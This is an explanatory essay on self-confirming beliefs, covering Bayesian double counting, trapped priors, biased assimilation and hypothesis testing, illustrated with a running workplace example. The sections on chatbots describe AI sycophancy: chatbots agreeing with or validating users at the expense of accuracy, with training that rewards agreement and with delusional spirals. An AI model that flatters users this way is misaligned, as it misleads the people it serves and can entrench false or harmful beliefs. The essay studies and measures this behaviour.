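# Self-confirming beliefs and echo chambers in conversation with AI

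## What it means for a belief to confirm itself

A self-confirming belief influences what a person later observes, so that the observations seem to support the belief whether or not it is true. Sociologists and psychologists have studied such beliefs since at least the 1940s, mostly in dealings between people, such as depositors and their bank, teachers and pupils, or opponents in a contest. The subject has come up again with AI chatbots because what a chatbot writes depends on what the user has just told it.

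Suppose Ruth suspects that her colleague Martin dislikes her. She sends him a draft and he answers, "Fine. Send it Thursday." The message sounds cold to her, and she counts it as one more sign that she was right, though Martin may only have been in a hurry. Email is easy to misread in this way. *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments which found that people tend to think they communicate better by email than they do. Misunderstandings were common even between people who knew each other, according to a summary in NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*. Because Ruth can't hear Martin's tone, she imagines one that fits her suspicion, then treats that tone as evidence for the suspicion.

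### Neighbouring cases

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a belief that makes itself true. In Merton's invented example, a solvent bank fails because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. Such a belief is self-fulfilling because it changes the world to match it, usually through people's actions. Ruth's belief that Martin dislikes her would be self-fulfilling if she snubbed him until he did dislike her. If she only reads coldness into his emails while he goes on liking her, her belief confirms itself but stays false.

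Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes the same distinction and adds a condition that is useful for self-confirming beliefs generally. At least some of the people involved must mistake the order of cause and effect, thinking that the belief followed the facts. British drivers don't make this mistake. They keep left because they expect other drivers to keep left, and the expectation comes true every day, but they know that this is a convention and that it reverses in France.

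A self-confirming belief also differs from ordinary stubbornness. A stubborn person doesn't respond to evidence, whereas someone with a self-confirming belief responds to what looks like evidence and can feel open-minded throughout. *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects* (Darley and Gross, 1983) reports an experiment with 70 Princeton students that illustrates the difference. Some students watched a film of a nine-year-old girl, Hannah, in either a run-down or a prosperous neighbourhood, and then estimated her ability. Whichever film they had seen, they mostly placed her close to her actual school grade. Other students watched the same films and then all saw the same footage of Hannah answering 25 test questions, in a performance the researchers had scripted to be uneven. Among these students, those who thought Hannah was well-off rated her higher in reading, mathematics and liberal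 arts than those who thought she was poor. They also estimated that she had got 94% of the easy questions right, against 79% in the other group, and judged the test to be harder. If the students had simply been stubborn about social class, the gap should have been as wide among those who hadn't seen the test, but it opened up after students watched it.

A belief may also keep being confirmed because it is true. Biggs distinguishes this from a self-confirming belief by asking whether the outcome would change if only the belief changed. If Martin really is hostile, Ruth would still find after a few weeks that he withholds files and talks over her in meetings, even if she had started out liking him. Confidence in a belief is justified when it keeps passing fair tests, whose results don't depend on what the tester believes and would probably have been different if the belief were false.

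In *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality*, Jussim (2017) argues that people's perceptions of one another are usually at least moderately accurate. On his reading of the literature, biases and self-fulfilling prophecies are real but, on average, "weak, fragile, and fleeting". He also points to several failed replications of classic expectancy studies. Small laboratory studies like the one with Hannah are therefore better evidence that a process can occur than that it explains much of what people ordinarily believe.

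### Bayes' rule, and the assumption that fails

Probability theory makes it possible to say exactly what goes wrong in Ruth's reasoning. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The credence someone holds before taking in a piece of evidence is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. It is convenient to restate both as odds, the probability for a hypothesis divided by the probability against it, so that a credence of 0.2 becomes odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule then says:

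posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under the hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose Ruth's prior that Martin is hostile is 0.2, and that he would send an email as short as this one 60% of the time if he were hostile and 30% of the time if he were not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so her odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, and her posterior is one third. The short email should make her somewhat more suspicious, but she should still think Martin is probably not hostile.

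Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes a series of updates easy to follow. In base 2, Ruth starts at log-odds of −2, and the email adds 1. If two more short emails are independent of the first, they add 1 each and bring her to +1, which is odds of 2 to 1, or a credence of about 0.67.

All this assumes that the evidence depends on the belief only in ways the believer allows for. Suppose Ruth records the tone of Martin's emails instead of their length, and now that she suspects him, almost anything he writes sounds cold to her. She is then about equally likely to hear coldness whether or not he is hostile, so the true likelihood ratio is about 1, its logarithm is about 0, and her credence should stay at 0.2. If she keeps using a ratio of 2, five emails take her log odds from −2 to +3, which is odds of 8 to 1, or a credence of 0.89. She has double counted by treating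 something that already reflects her belief as independent evidence for it.

The qualification about allowing for a belief's influence matters because plenty of good evidence depends on belief in some way. A doctor orders a blood test because she suspects a disease, but her suspicion does not alter the laboratory result, so the usual likelihood ratio still holds. If the belief does alter the result, someone who knows by how much can use a smaller ratio. Ruth, for example, could tell herself that she hears coldness in everything this month and give the tone no weight.

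*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) uses the same running sum, adding one log-likelihood for each new piece of data. If the data come from the real process, a long run of data will favour whichever hypothesis best matches that process. If someone instead picks the data to fit the believer's current hypothesis, and the believer takes them for an unbiased sample, the sum increasingly favours that hypothesis whether it is true or false. The believer in this account has no desire to be proved right and updates correctly, but from a wrong assumption about where the data came from.

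### Four routes from a belief to its evidence

Ruth's belief confirms itself through her interpretation of the email. The email is the same whatever she believes, but her belief determines what she takes it to mean. Some people habitually interpret others' behavior as hostile. *Perceiving the evil eye*, a study of violent and non-violent offenders, describes a "hostile attribution bias", the tendency of aggression-prone people to infer hostile intent even in ambiguous circumstances. Darley and Gross found a less obvious version, in which students explained away whatever did not fit their expectations. They took a wrong answer from a supposedly bright child as evidence that the test was hard. The extreme case is a trapped prior, a belief that dominates perception so strongly that contrary experience no longer corrects it.

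A belief can also affect its own evidence by influencing what a person chooses to observe. Ruth rereads Martin's three curt emails and not the friendly ones, or she asks about him only from a colleague who has quarrelled with him. The standard laboratory example is the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number task, which Batista and Griffiths describe. Participants had to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. Someone who guessed "increasing even numbers" would typically try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted, and grow more confident, although the rule was "increasing numbers" and 1-2-3 would have fitted too. Testing cases that should fit the guess is often sensible, and is close to the best strategy when what you're looking for is rare. It misleads when the guess is narrower than the truth, because every such test passes. Web searches can be biased in the same way, for example when someone worried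 about coffee types "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects".

In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to existing beliefs. This covers two routes by which a belief can confirm itself: interpretation and the choice of what to observe. The other two routes don't require such partiality, because the evidence can be skewed before it reaches the believer.

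One way a belief can confirm itself is by changing how the believer acts. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, put 108 male students into groups of three and had two from each group compete on reaction time. The players took turns with a "noise weapon" that could send the opponent sound at any of six levels. Before play, one of the two read what he took to be his opponent's questionnaire, which the experimenters had written to suggest either a hostile or a gentle person. Among players expecting hostility, 61% used noise averaging in the top half of the range, against 28% of those expecting gentleness. Their opponents responded in kind, with those labeled hostile averaging about 4 on the six-point scale and those labeled gentle about 3.1, although the labels had nothing to do with what they were like. Afterwards, the players who had read the hostile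 questionnaire rated their opponents as more aggressive.

The second half of the experiment helps show whether such a belief comes true or only seems to. Each labelled student next played the third member of his group, who had read nothing about him. The experimenters had encouraged some of the labelled students to see their noise levels as a sign of their own character, and among these students the difference persisted (4.30 for those labelled hostile, 2.70 for the others). They had led the rest to see their noise as a reaction to the opponent, and among those students the difference disappeared (3.35 for those labelled hostile, 3.77 for the others). In this second group, then, the first player had seen real hostile behaviour but drawn a false conclusion about the man's character. Snyder and Swann compare the process to an example from the psychologist George Kelly, in which a man tests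 his theory that a neighbour is hostile by throwing rocks at the neighbour's dog.

The fourth route is through the replies of other people or machines. Ruth tells a friend about the email in her own words, which make it sound cold, and the friend, who has never met Martin, agrees that he sounds awful. The friend's agreement is based largely on Ruth's own account, so if she treats it as a second opinion, she is double counting again. When a whole group repeats a belief back to its members and distrusts outside sources, it is an echo chamber.

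### Why chatbots bear on the fourth route

Ruth might take the email to a chatbot instead. If she asks, "Why is my colleague being so hostile to me?", the question assumes that he is hostile, and a cooperative reply will tend to build on that assumption. A search engine also responds to loaded wording, but it selects from pages that other people wrote for other purposes. Batista and Griffiths stress that the language model behind a chatbot generates its content on demand. It can write a new explanation of Martin's hostility to fit the details Ruth gave, then another to fit her next message. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the user shapes the model's output turn by turn while the output shapes the user's beliefs. In the worst case, the exchange becomes a delusional spiral, in which confidence in a false belief grows as each side's messages reinforce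 the other's.

How much a chatbot merely repeats the user's belief depends a good deal on sycophancy, its tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, developers have people rate a model's replies and then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. Au Yeung and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not those answers are accurate. The training can therefore reward agreement as well as helpfulness.

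The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how sycophancy weakens a chatbot's agreement as evidence. Suppose a chatbot agrees with users 90% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, which should raise Ruth's confidence in her belief from 0.20 to about 0.22. If she takes it for an impartial adviser that agrees with 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, she will use a ratio of 4 and end up at 0.5. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the loop runs only if the reply depends on what the user believes and the user fails to allow for that. A chatbot that replied "two short sentences tell you very little about him" would be giving Ruth information that did not come from her own belief.

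### What each kind of evidence can establish

Mathematical models can show that a loop is possible and which assumptions it needs. In the calculation above, the damage comes from the gap between 1.125 and 4. But the inputs were chosen by hand, so the calculation can't show how often real chatbots agree with users or how much real users discount that agreement.

An audit measures the chatbot's side of the conversation by sending it prepared messages and counting how often it goes along with them. This applies Biggs's counterfactual to a machine, since the auditor keeps the facts fixed, changes the stated belief, and checks whether the answer changes. Batista and Griffiths suggest a version anyone can try, asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer "or is it just me?" and then asking the same question with "shorter". They expect the chatbot to agree both times. An audit's results apply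 to the models and prompts tested, and because no human user takes part, they cannot show that anyone's belief changed.

To show that talking to a chatbot changed someone's beliefs, researchers need experiments that randomly assign people to chatbots. Biggs regards experiments as the strongest proof that false or arbitrary beliefs can become self-fulfilling. He also thinks that they understate the effect, because participants expect tricks. In one caffeine study, a third of the people who received a placebo, and were told so, still believed that they had taken caffeine. It is unclear whether experiments with chatbots also understate the effect. A participant who spends ten minutes on a number puzzle and has no stake in it may be easier to sway than someone defending a political conviction, or harder to sway than someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for months.

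Chat logs preserve the original words in order, so a reader can see who first raised an idea, whether the chatbot endorsed it, and what the user wrote next. But the logs can't show what the same person would have come to believe with a different chatbot or with none, and they leave out whatever else was going on in the user's life.

A clinician writing a case report can include some of the person's history, such as earlier illness, lost sleep and what happened when the person stopped using the chatbot. A careful report establishes how a particular person became ill while using a chatbot heavily. It is much harder to tell from single cases whether the chatbot caused the illness or only supplied the subject matter for a delusion that would have developed anyway. Au Yeung and colleagues add that dramatic cases are the most likely to reach journals and newspapers, and that data are lacking on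 how many people use chatbots just as intensively without apparent harm.

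## Models in which a belief changes how evidence is perceived

People given a white wine dyed red will often say that it tastes like red wine. They don't notice themselves striking a compromise between the taste and the colour. A common explanation treats perception as a weighted average of what a person expects and what reaches the senses. The weights depend on precision, the inverse of variance, so a vague expectation counts for little against a sharp sensation, and a blurred sensation counts for little against a firm expectation:

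percept = w × expectation + (1 − w) × sensation

w = precision of expectation / (precision of expectation + precision of sensation)

Suppose Ruth expects Martin's emails to rate 8 on a ten-point scale of coldness. His latest email would rate 4 to a reader with no expectations. An email carries little tone, so her expectation might be three times as precise as the sensation. Then w is 0.75 and the email strikes her as a 7. If Martin said the same words to her face, she would hear his tone, so the sensation might be three times as precise as her expectation, and the remark would strike her as a 5.

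Mixing the two is reasonable. If Ruth's expectation is sound, relying on it when the signal is poor will make her more accurate on average. Whether the mixing causes a problem depends on what she does next with the 7.

### Trapped priors

In *Better safe than sorry*, Van den Bergh, Brosschot and colleagues (2020) attribute worry, vague autobiographical memories, faulty fear learning and heightened reporting of bodily symptoms to a single strategy, though psychologists have tended to study them separately. In their account, the brain gives sensory detail unusually low precision and relies on expectations of threat. This makes a person less likely to miss a danger, but it also makes it harder to learn that there was none.

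A trapped prior is a belief that ordinary experience fails to correct because the belief changes how that experience is perceived. For example, a man with a phobia of dogs might spend an hour in a room with a calm Rottweiler. His senses take in a dog wagging its tail, but he expects danger so strongly that he sees a bounce as a lunge and hears a whine as a growl, and he leaves thinking he narrowly escaped. Even if he knows the dog was harmless, he has spent an hour terrified near a dog, which can strengthen his association between dogs and fear. On this account, strong emotion makes trapping more likely because the brain protects itself from an unbearable experience by taking in less of it. But a system with no emotions could in principle have the same problem if it gave too much weight to its expectations.

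This would explain why therapists treating a fear of dogs often begin with photographs, then move to a puppy in a cage, and only much later to a large dog. A photograph is mild enough for the patient to perceive as safe, so he can learn from it. This also suggests that a prior is trapped only relative to the evidence a person is likely to meet, since the right sequence of experiences can still shift it.

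The same account extends to politics. A voter convinced that the other party is malicious may hear even a mildly worded proposal about crime or public health as cover for something sinister, so the proposal seems to confirm the malice. This plausibly describes some partisans, but they differ from phobic patients in important ways. Partisans usually hear about events from other people, whom they may have reasons to distrust. They may also lose friends by changing their minds, whereas the man with the phobia would be glad to lose his fear.

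The account relies on examples and gives no estimate of how common trapping is. Many children frightened by a dog stop being afraid after meeting a few friendly ones, so phobias are a poor guide to beliefs in general. To show that a political belief is trapped, researchers would need to measure how strongly the person's expectations shape what he perceives, using evidence other than his not having changed his mind.

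If the man expects a threat of 10 and the dog presents a threat of 0, a weighted average must be below 10, even if his expectation gets nearly all the weight. The encounter should therefore leave him slightly less afraid. To explain why he stays afraid, the account also needs a rule for how he updates his expectation based on what he perceived.

### Counting a percept as fresh data

In a made-up example, a woman's fear of dogs amounts to a belief that the typical dog poses a threat of 10, when the true figure is 0. Her belief has the same weight as observations of nine earlier dogs. She then meets a series of dogs that all pose a threat of 0.

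If she updates correctly, she averages the first new dog with her nine earlier ones and gets 9. After nine new dogs her error has halved to 5, and it keeps shrinking towards 0.

Now suppose her perception does this averaging before she is aware of it. The first dog strikes her as a 9. That 9 is already the right updated belief, and she would learn at the proper rate if she adopted it. Instead she treats it as raw data and averages it with nine 10s, which gives 9.9. She has counted her prior twice, once in perceiving the dog and again in learning from it.

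Her long-run belief depends on how much weight her perception gives to the prior as she gets older. If the weight stays at 90%, each dog still moves her belief slightly towards the truth. It would take about 9,700 dogs to halve her error, but the error would eventually vanish, as it would for any fixed weight below 100%.

But the weight may grow, because each dog she counts makes her belief seem better supported. In general, suppose that her belief is currently worth N observations and is wrong by an amount e. The next percept is wrong by e × N/(N + 1). When she averages this percept into her belief as one more observation, the belief's new error is

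e × N(N + 2)/(N + 1)²

Starting from a prior worth n observations and multiplying these factors together over t encounters, most of the terms cancel. The share of the original error that remains is

n(n + t + 1) / ((n + 1)(n + t))

As t grows, this approaches n/(n + 1). With n = 9, she keeps 90% of her error for ever.

| Dogs met | Error left, correct updating | Error left, perception fixed at 90% prior | Error left, prior's weight grows |
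| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 47% | 93% | 95% |
| 100 | 8% | 78% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 63% | 90% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, prove the same result in a model with noisy signals. Their agent uses Bayes' rule to interpret each signal, then again to update on that interpretation. The agent's beliefs always settle, and with probability one they settle on something false. Early signals keep more influence than later ones. When the prior counts as much as one observation, it ends up with half the total weight, while the first signal gets a sixth, the second a twelfth and the third a twentieth. A correct Bayesian would give every signal the same weight, and the prior's influence would shrink toward zero.

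In this model the woman's fear gets stuck but never grows. It can grow only if she also discards her uncertainty about each dog and records the dog simply as dangerous or safe. Suppose 99 of the last 100 dogs struck her as dangerous. She now meets a calm one and combines its behaviour with her expectation to conclude that it is 95% likely to be dangerous. Recording the 95% would slightly lower her general estimate, but if she records only "another dangerous dog", her tally rises to 100 out of 101 and she becomes more afraid after meeting a calm dog.

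### Misreading contrary signals

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) presents an influential economic model of belief that uses this kind of all-or-nothing reading. One of two hypotheses is true, and a person receives a series of signals, each pointing to the true one with probability θ, above one half. When a signal goes against the hypothesis she currently thinks more likely, she misreads it as supporting that hypothesis with probability q. She then applies Bayes' rule, unaware that she has misread anything.

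Suppose that Martin is friendly and that the tone of his emails matches his attitude 60% of the time. Of 100 emails, 60 sound friendly and 40 sound hostile. Ruth already leans towards thinking he is hostile and misreads a quarter of the friendly ones, so she counts 55 hostile emails and 45 friendly ones. Her odds that Martin is hostile rise by a factor of 1.5 (0.6/0.4) with each email she reads as hostile and fall by the same factor with each one she reads as friendly. The ten extra hostile emails multiply her odds by about 58, whereas a fair reading would have divided them by about 3,300.

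The amount of misreading that it takes to produce this drift follows from the proportion of emails she reads as hostile. That proportion is (1 − θ), for the emails that really do sound hostile, plus θq, for the friendly ones she gets wrong. Her false belief tends to strengthen if the total exceeds one half:

(1 − θ) + θq > 1/2, so q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

With θ = 0.6, the threshold is one in six. If Ruth misreads one friendly email in ten, the evidence will still tend to correct her belief, but if she misreads one in five, it won't. The threshold rises as the evidence gets clearer. If the tone of an email were right 90% of the time, the threshold would be 44%.

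Passing the threshold makes a lasting mistake possible but doesn't guarantee it. A run of friendly emails may bring Ruth back to even odds and then to the view that Martin likes her, and her misreading would then reinforce a correct belief. The outcome depends heavily on the early emails. If she misreads a quarter of the friendly emails and has counted one more hostile email than friendly ones, the chance that she never returns to even odds is 18%. If she has counted five more, it is 63%.

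Rabin and Schrag's model also shows that such a person is overconfident. A friend who knew about Ruth's bias would discount the emails she calls hostile, because she misreads some friendly ones that way. He would give full weight to any she calls friendly, because she never misreads a hostile email as friendly while she suspects Martin. Suppose she starts at even odds, correctly reads one email as hostile, and then counts six more as hostile and five as friendly without ever returning to even odds. She will put the probability that Martin is hostile at 69%, while her friend, using the same list, should put it at about 46%. Rabin and Schrag point out that the hypothesis a biased person favours can be more likely false than true.

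### Evidence that could go either way

Rabin and Schrag assume a rate of misreading without explaining where it comes from. Fryer and colleagues derive it from ambiguous evidence and limited memory in the simpler of their two models. Some signals clearly favour A, some clearly favour B, and a fraction π could be read either way. When a signal is ambiguous, the agent picks the reading that her current beliefs make more likely and remembers only that reading, so she later treats the signal as if it had been clear.

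They give the example of a parent who is unsure whether children do better with close supervision or with more freedom. Some situations plainly call for stepping in and others plainly don't, and in the rest she follows her current view. Years later she remembers stepping in most of the time, but not which occasions were judgement calls, so she concludes that children need a lot of supervision. A parent who initially leaned towards freedom can face the same situations and reach the opposite conclusion.

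An ambiguous signal stored in line with the agent's belief has the same effect as a misread one. If clear signals are right with probability p, an agent risks settling on a falsehood when the share of ambiguous signals, π, exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). This is Rabin and Schrag's threshold in different notation. In one of Fryer and colleagues' examples, p is two thirds, so the threshold is a quarter, and half the signals are ambiguous. Two agents see the same ten signals, of which three clearly favour A, two clearly favour B and five are ambiguous. The agent who starts with a credence of 0.75 in A ends above 0.99, and the one who starts at 0.25 ends below 0.05. If both had ignored the ambiguous signals, they would have moved towards A, to about 0.86 and 0.40.

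This habit is partly reasonable, because the parent must act before she knows which approach is right. If she cares mainly about getting today's decision right, following her current belief is close to the best policy available. The harm comes later, when she learns from her own guesses. Fryer and colleagues show that a patient enough person who read ambiguous signals at random for a long initial period, and followed her belief only after that, could do almost as well as someone who knew the truth from the start. Real parents are unlikely to decide at random, but they could note which decisions had been close, and that would also deal with the problem.

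### Whether people update this way

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) reported the best-known experiment on biased assimilation, the tendency to read mixed evidence in favor of what one already believes. They chose 48 undergraduates with strong views for or against the death penalty and had them read about two studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The experimenters had invented both studies and swapped their methods for some of the students, so that neither conclusion had better research behind it. On a scale from −8 to +8, supporters of the death penalty rated the study on their side at about +2 and the other at about −2. Opponents showed a somewhat smaller gap in the other direction. Both groups said they had become more convinced of their original views.

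These students were unusually committed, and they judged their own changes in opinion. Fryer and colleagues ran a larger test with 608 online participants not selected for extreme opinions. Participants gave their opinion on whether the death penalty deters murder, read six summaries of real research, rated what each one showed, and gave their opinion again. They did the same for whether human activity causes rising temperatures. All ratings ran from −8 to +8.

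Prior beliefs affected interpretation only slightly. Each extra point of prior belief in human-caused warming raised a participant's rating of a favourable summary by about 0.13 points and of an unclear one by about 0.08. Between people at opposite ends of the belief scale, the difference is roughly two points for favourable summaries and one point for unclear ones. The content of the summaries mattered far more. A participant with no leaning rated the favourable climate summaries at about +5.4 and the unfavourable ones at about −3.9.

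The evidence that beliefs moved apart is weaker. Opinions on climate became more spread out after the reading, and a test of the variance gave a p-value of 0.04. For the death penalty, the topic on which Lord and colleagues had found polarization, the p-value was 0.45. Fryer and colleagues also report that more than half of their participants moved further from the average opinion on at least one topic, but this is weak evidence because small random changes in people's answers would often produce the same result.

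Studies of financial decisions give some support to the models' emphasis on early evidence. In an experiment by Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, people judged financial advisers, and almost two thirds of the participants made choices consistent with interpreting unclear signals as confirming their current view. Hirshleifer, Lourie and colleagues (2021), in *First Impression Bias*, found a similar pattern among professional stock analysts. An analyst's earnings forecasts for a company tended to be too optimistic if the company had done especially well in the year before the analyst began to follow it, and too pessimistic if it had done badly. Bad first impressions had a larger and longer-lasting effect than good ones. Analysts regularly see how a company's earnings compare with their forecasts, so clear feedback doesn't always remove the bias.

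Expectations can also push perception away from what was expected. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2019) note that when an outcome differs from what a person expected, she may perceive it as closer to her expectation than it was (assimilation) or further from it (contrast). A decent film can seem poor after glowing reviews. If Ruth expected an insult and got a merely brisk reply, she might find it warm. Models in which the percept always lies between expectation and sensation leave out contrast. Where contrast is stronger than assimilation, a belief will tend to undermine itself.

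### When moving apart is rational

A perfect Bayesian would also give uneven ratings like those in the 1979 experiment, even though they look like bias. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty has a credence of 0.9 that it deters murder. He thinks that 80% of studies are sound, that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and that an unsound one is right half the time. If a study finds deterrence, he should raise his credence that it is sound from 0.80 to 0.87. If it finds none, he should lower it to 0.59. A surprising result is some evidence that a study is unsound, because he expects unsound studies to produce such results more often.

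He should not become more convinced, because two studies with equally good methods, one on each side, should cancel out and leave him at 0.90. He goes wrong if he uses his belief to grade the studies, at 0.87 and 0.59, and then updates as though he had obtained those grades independently. That would take him from 0.90 to about 0.95. An opponent who started at 0.10 and reasoned the same way would end at about 0.05. Their ratings of the studies are defensible, but using them to become more certain counts their prior beliefs twice.

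Two people can sometimes respond correctly to the same evidence by moving in opposite directions, but only if they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means. Suppose two colleagues each have a credence of 0.5 that Martin is hostile when he sends round an email full of lavish praise. One thinks his praise is usually sincere, so that such an email is three times as likely if he is friendly as if he is hostile. The other has heard that Martin uses praise to mock people he dislikes, and thinks the email is three times as likely if he is hostile. The first colleague's credence that Martin is hostile should fall to 0.25, and the second's should rise to 0.75. Both follow Bayes' rule, so any mistake would be in their earlier beliefs about how Martin uses praise.

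Fryer and colleagues cite models by Benoît and Dubra (2014) and by Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) that depend on this kind of second question. They accept that such a model could explain their results if participants differed enough in their background knowledge. They doubt that any experiment could rule out Bayesian updating altogether, because one can always suppose that the participants held some richer set of beliefs under which their answers made sense.

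Letting evidence build up is a better test of the difference. In the fully rational models that Fryer and colleagues discuss, people who get rich enough observations eventually agree on the truth. The two colleagues reading Martin's emails would learn from enough of them whether he was sarcastic. In the double-updating model, people can grow steadily more certain of opposite conclusions, however much of the same evidence they see. A half-hour session with six summaries is too short to tell the two kinds of model apart.

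### Whether a biased experience justifies a belief

Ruth might say in her defence that she is only going by how the email sounded. In *The Rationality of Perception*, Siegel (2018) considers someone in the same position, Jill, who fears that Jack is angry with her. Because of this fear, his face looks angry to her when they meet. Siegel argues that Jill's experience is "hijacked", meaning that her prior outlook influenced it too much and Jack's actual face too little. A hijacked experience gives her less reason to believe that Jack is angry than an ordinary one would.

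Siegel argues that an experience can result from something like an inference, and that a bad inference produces a poorly supported conclusion. If Jill had consciously reasoned, "I'm afraid he is angry, so he is angry," nobody would think her conclusion well supported. Siegel holds that it makes little difference if the same step happens before Jill is aware of the experience. Philosophers have traditionally held that beliefs can be rational or irrational but experiences can't, because experiences simply happen to us. Siegel replies that many beliefs can't be changed by deliberation either, and philosophers still assess them as rational or irrational.

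The philosopher Andy Clark accepts that experiences can be irrational, but he thinks hijacking is much rarer than Siegel suggests. He reserves the term for cases such as psychosis, in which a person's whole way of gathering information prevents correction. Jill, by contrast, could still discover her mistake by talking to Jack. Siegel replies that being open to correction is a different virtue from having good grounds. Someone who decides that guests left a party early because they feared the snacks would sunburn them has reasoned badly, even if he drops the idea as soon as a friend questions it.

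Clark also compares Jill with a driver in fog, who sees her car as moving more slowly than it is because she expects low speeds. He asks why Jill's experience isn't reasonable if the driver's is. Siegel replies that the visual signal in fog is poor, so it makes sense to give it low precision and rely more on expectation. But Jack may be standing in good light a few feet away, and then there would be no comparable reason for Jill's perceptual system to treat his face as noise.

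Their last disagreement is about whether an experience that a belief helped to produce can then strengthen that belief. Clark says it normally can, while Siegel says it depends on what has already been stored. Martin's short email justified raising Ruth's credence in his hostility from 0.2 to one third. If she stores the new figure and then raises it again, to 0.5, because the email felt cold, she has used the same email twice. She can avoid this by going back to 0.2 and updating once on the experience. Siegel, drawing on work by Jonna Vance, concludes that a Bayesian mind can avoid double counting but isn't guaranteed to, and that the person may be unable to tell when it occurs.

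Many philosophers would still defend Jill. They hold that the way things appear to a person justifies belief unless she has some reason to distrust it. Jack looks angry to Jill, and she has no idea that her fear is responsible. It is hard to see what else she should believe, since disregarding a clear experience for no reason would also be irrational. On this view, Jill is justified in trusting her eyes, and her only fault is the original fear, if that was unjustified.

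Jenkin (2025), in *Encapsulated Failures*, takes a position between these views on a closely related case. Suppose you know that your friend is frowning because of a headache, but when you glance at him you automatically believe that he is angry. The part of your mind that detects emotion can't use what you know about the headache. Jenkin argues that the belief is still irrational, because you have a reason against it and the belief doesn't respond to that reason. But it is less irrational than if you had ignored the headache out of laziness or pride. Jill's case is somewhat different, because she may have no such reason against her belief.

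The default view and Siegel's view lead to the same advice once Jill learns that her fear affects what she sees. She then has a reason to distrust what she sees, so the default no longer justifies her belief. Looking at Jack's face again won't help much, because her fear will affect the second look too. She would do better to ask him, or someone who was in the room and doesn't share her suspicion.

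## Models in which a belief decides what evidence arrives

Suppose Ruth correctly understands every email she reads from Martin. She may still believe wrongly that he dislikes her, because that belief influences which of his emails she reads, whether she writes to him, and how she treats him. Psychologists and economists have modelled learners like Ruth, who interpret evidence accurately but whose beliefs affect what evidence they receive.

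### Testing only the cases that should fit

In Wason's number task, someone who guesses that the rule behind 2-4-6 is "numbers that go up by two" typically proposes triples such as 6-8-10. The experimenter says yes to each, because the actual rule is "increasing numbers".

Wason described participants who do this as seeking confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, say they use a positive test strategy, in which they check cases that should have the property if the guess is right. A negative test checks a case that should lack it. In Wason's task, only negative tests can expose the mistake, as when a participant tries 2-4-7 and gets a yes.

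The rules "up by two" and "increasing" both guarantee a yes to 6-8-10, so that answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. Someone weighing only those two rules should gain no confidence from it. Participants who do gain confidence are perhaps comparing their guess with a vague "something else", which would make a run of yeses surprising.

With other rules, the same guess would call for other tests:

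| Actual rule | "Up by two" is | Can a positive test expose the error? | Can a negative test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Increasing numbers | too narrow | No | Yes (2-4-7 gets a yes) |
| Three even numbers | partly right | Yes (1-3-5 gets a no) | Yes (4-6-2 gets a yes) |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | Yes (1-3-5 gets a no) | No |

People usually can't tell which row they are in, but they may know roughly how common the thing they are investigating is. Suppose that a disease affects 100 people in a population of 10,000, and that a doctor's risk profile also picks out 100 people, half of whom have it. If she examines someone who fits the profile, she has a 50% chance of finding an error, namely a healthy person. Among the 9,900 who don't fit there are 50 missed cases, so examining one of them has a 0.5% chance of finding an error. The positive test is 99 times as likely to prove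 her wrong. In general, if p is the proportion of cases with the property, and the guess picks out the same proportion, then

error rate of positive tests = error rate of negative tests × (1 − p)/p

Positive tests are therefore better whenever the property is rarer than one half. Klayman and Ha argue that positive testing is a good general habit because most of what people try to explain is rare. Wason's task doesn't meet the other condition, that the guess should be about the right size. About one in six triples drawn at random from a large range of numbers is increasing, but hardly any go up by exactly two. Someone who tried ten random triples would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one yes that refuted the guess.

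Ruth makes the participants' mistake if she thinks Martin is curt only with her, when he is curt with everyone. She can't discover her error by rereading his emails to her, because they are all curt, as she expects. She has to read his emails to other people, which she expects to be warm.

Telling people to look for cases that should fail doesn't help when their guess is too broad. Klayman and Ha report that Tweney and colleagues had more success by changing the task. The experimenters labeled each triple DAX if it was increasing and MED if it wasn't. Participants made even fewer negative tests than usual, but they did much better, because they treated MED as a second rule to discover and made positive tests of that too. Ruth could similarly ask whom Martin is warm to and look for examples.

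In both versions the participants choose the triples themselves. Batista and Griffiths have since run a version in which a chatbot supplies them.

### Avoiding what once went badly

Someone who expects a bad experience may stop testing that expectation, and so get even less evidence than a person who chooses poor tests. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. They offered it as an alternative to the usual explanations, based on character or culture, of why people and organisations avoid risk and resist change.

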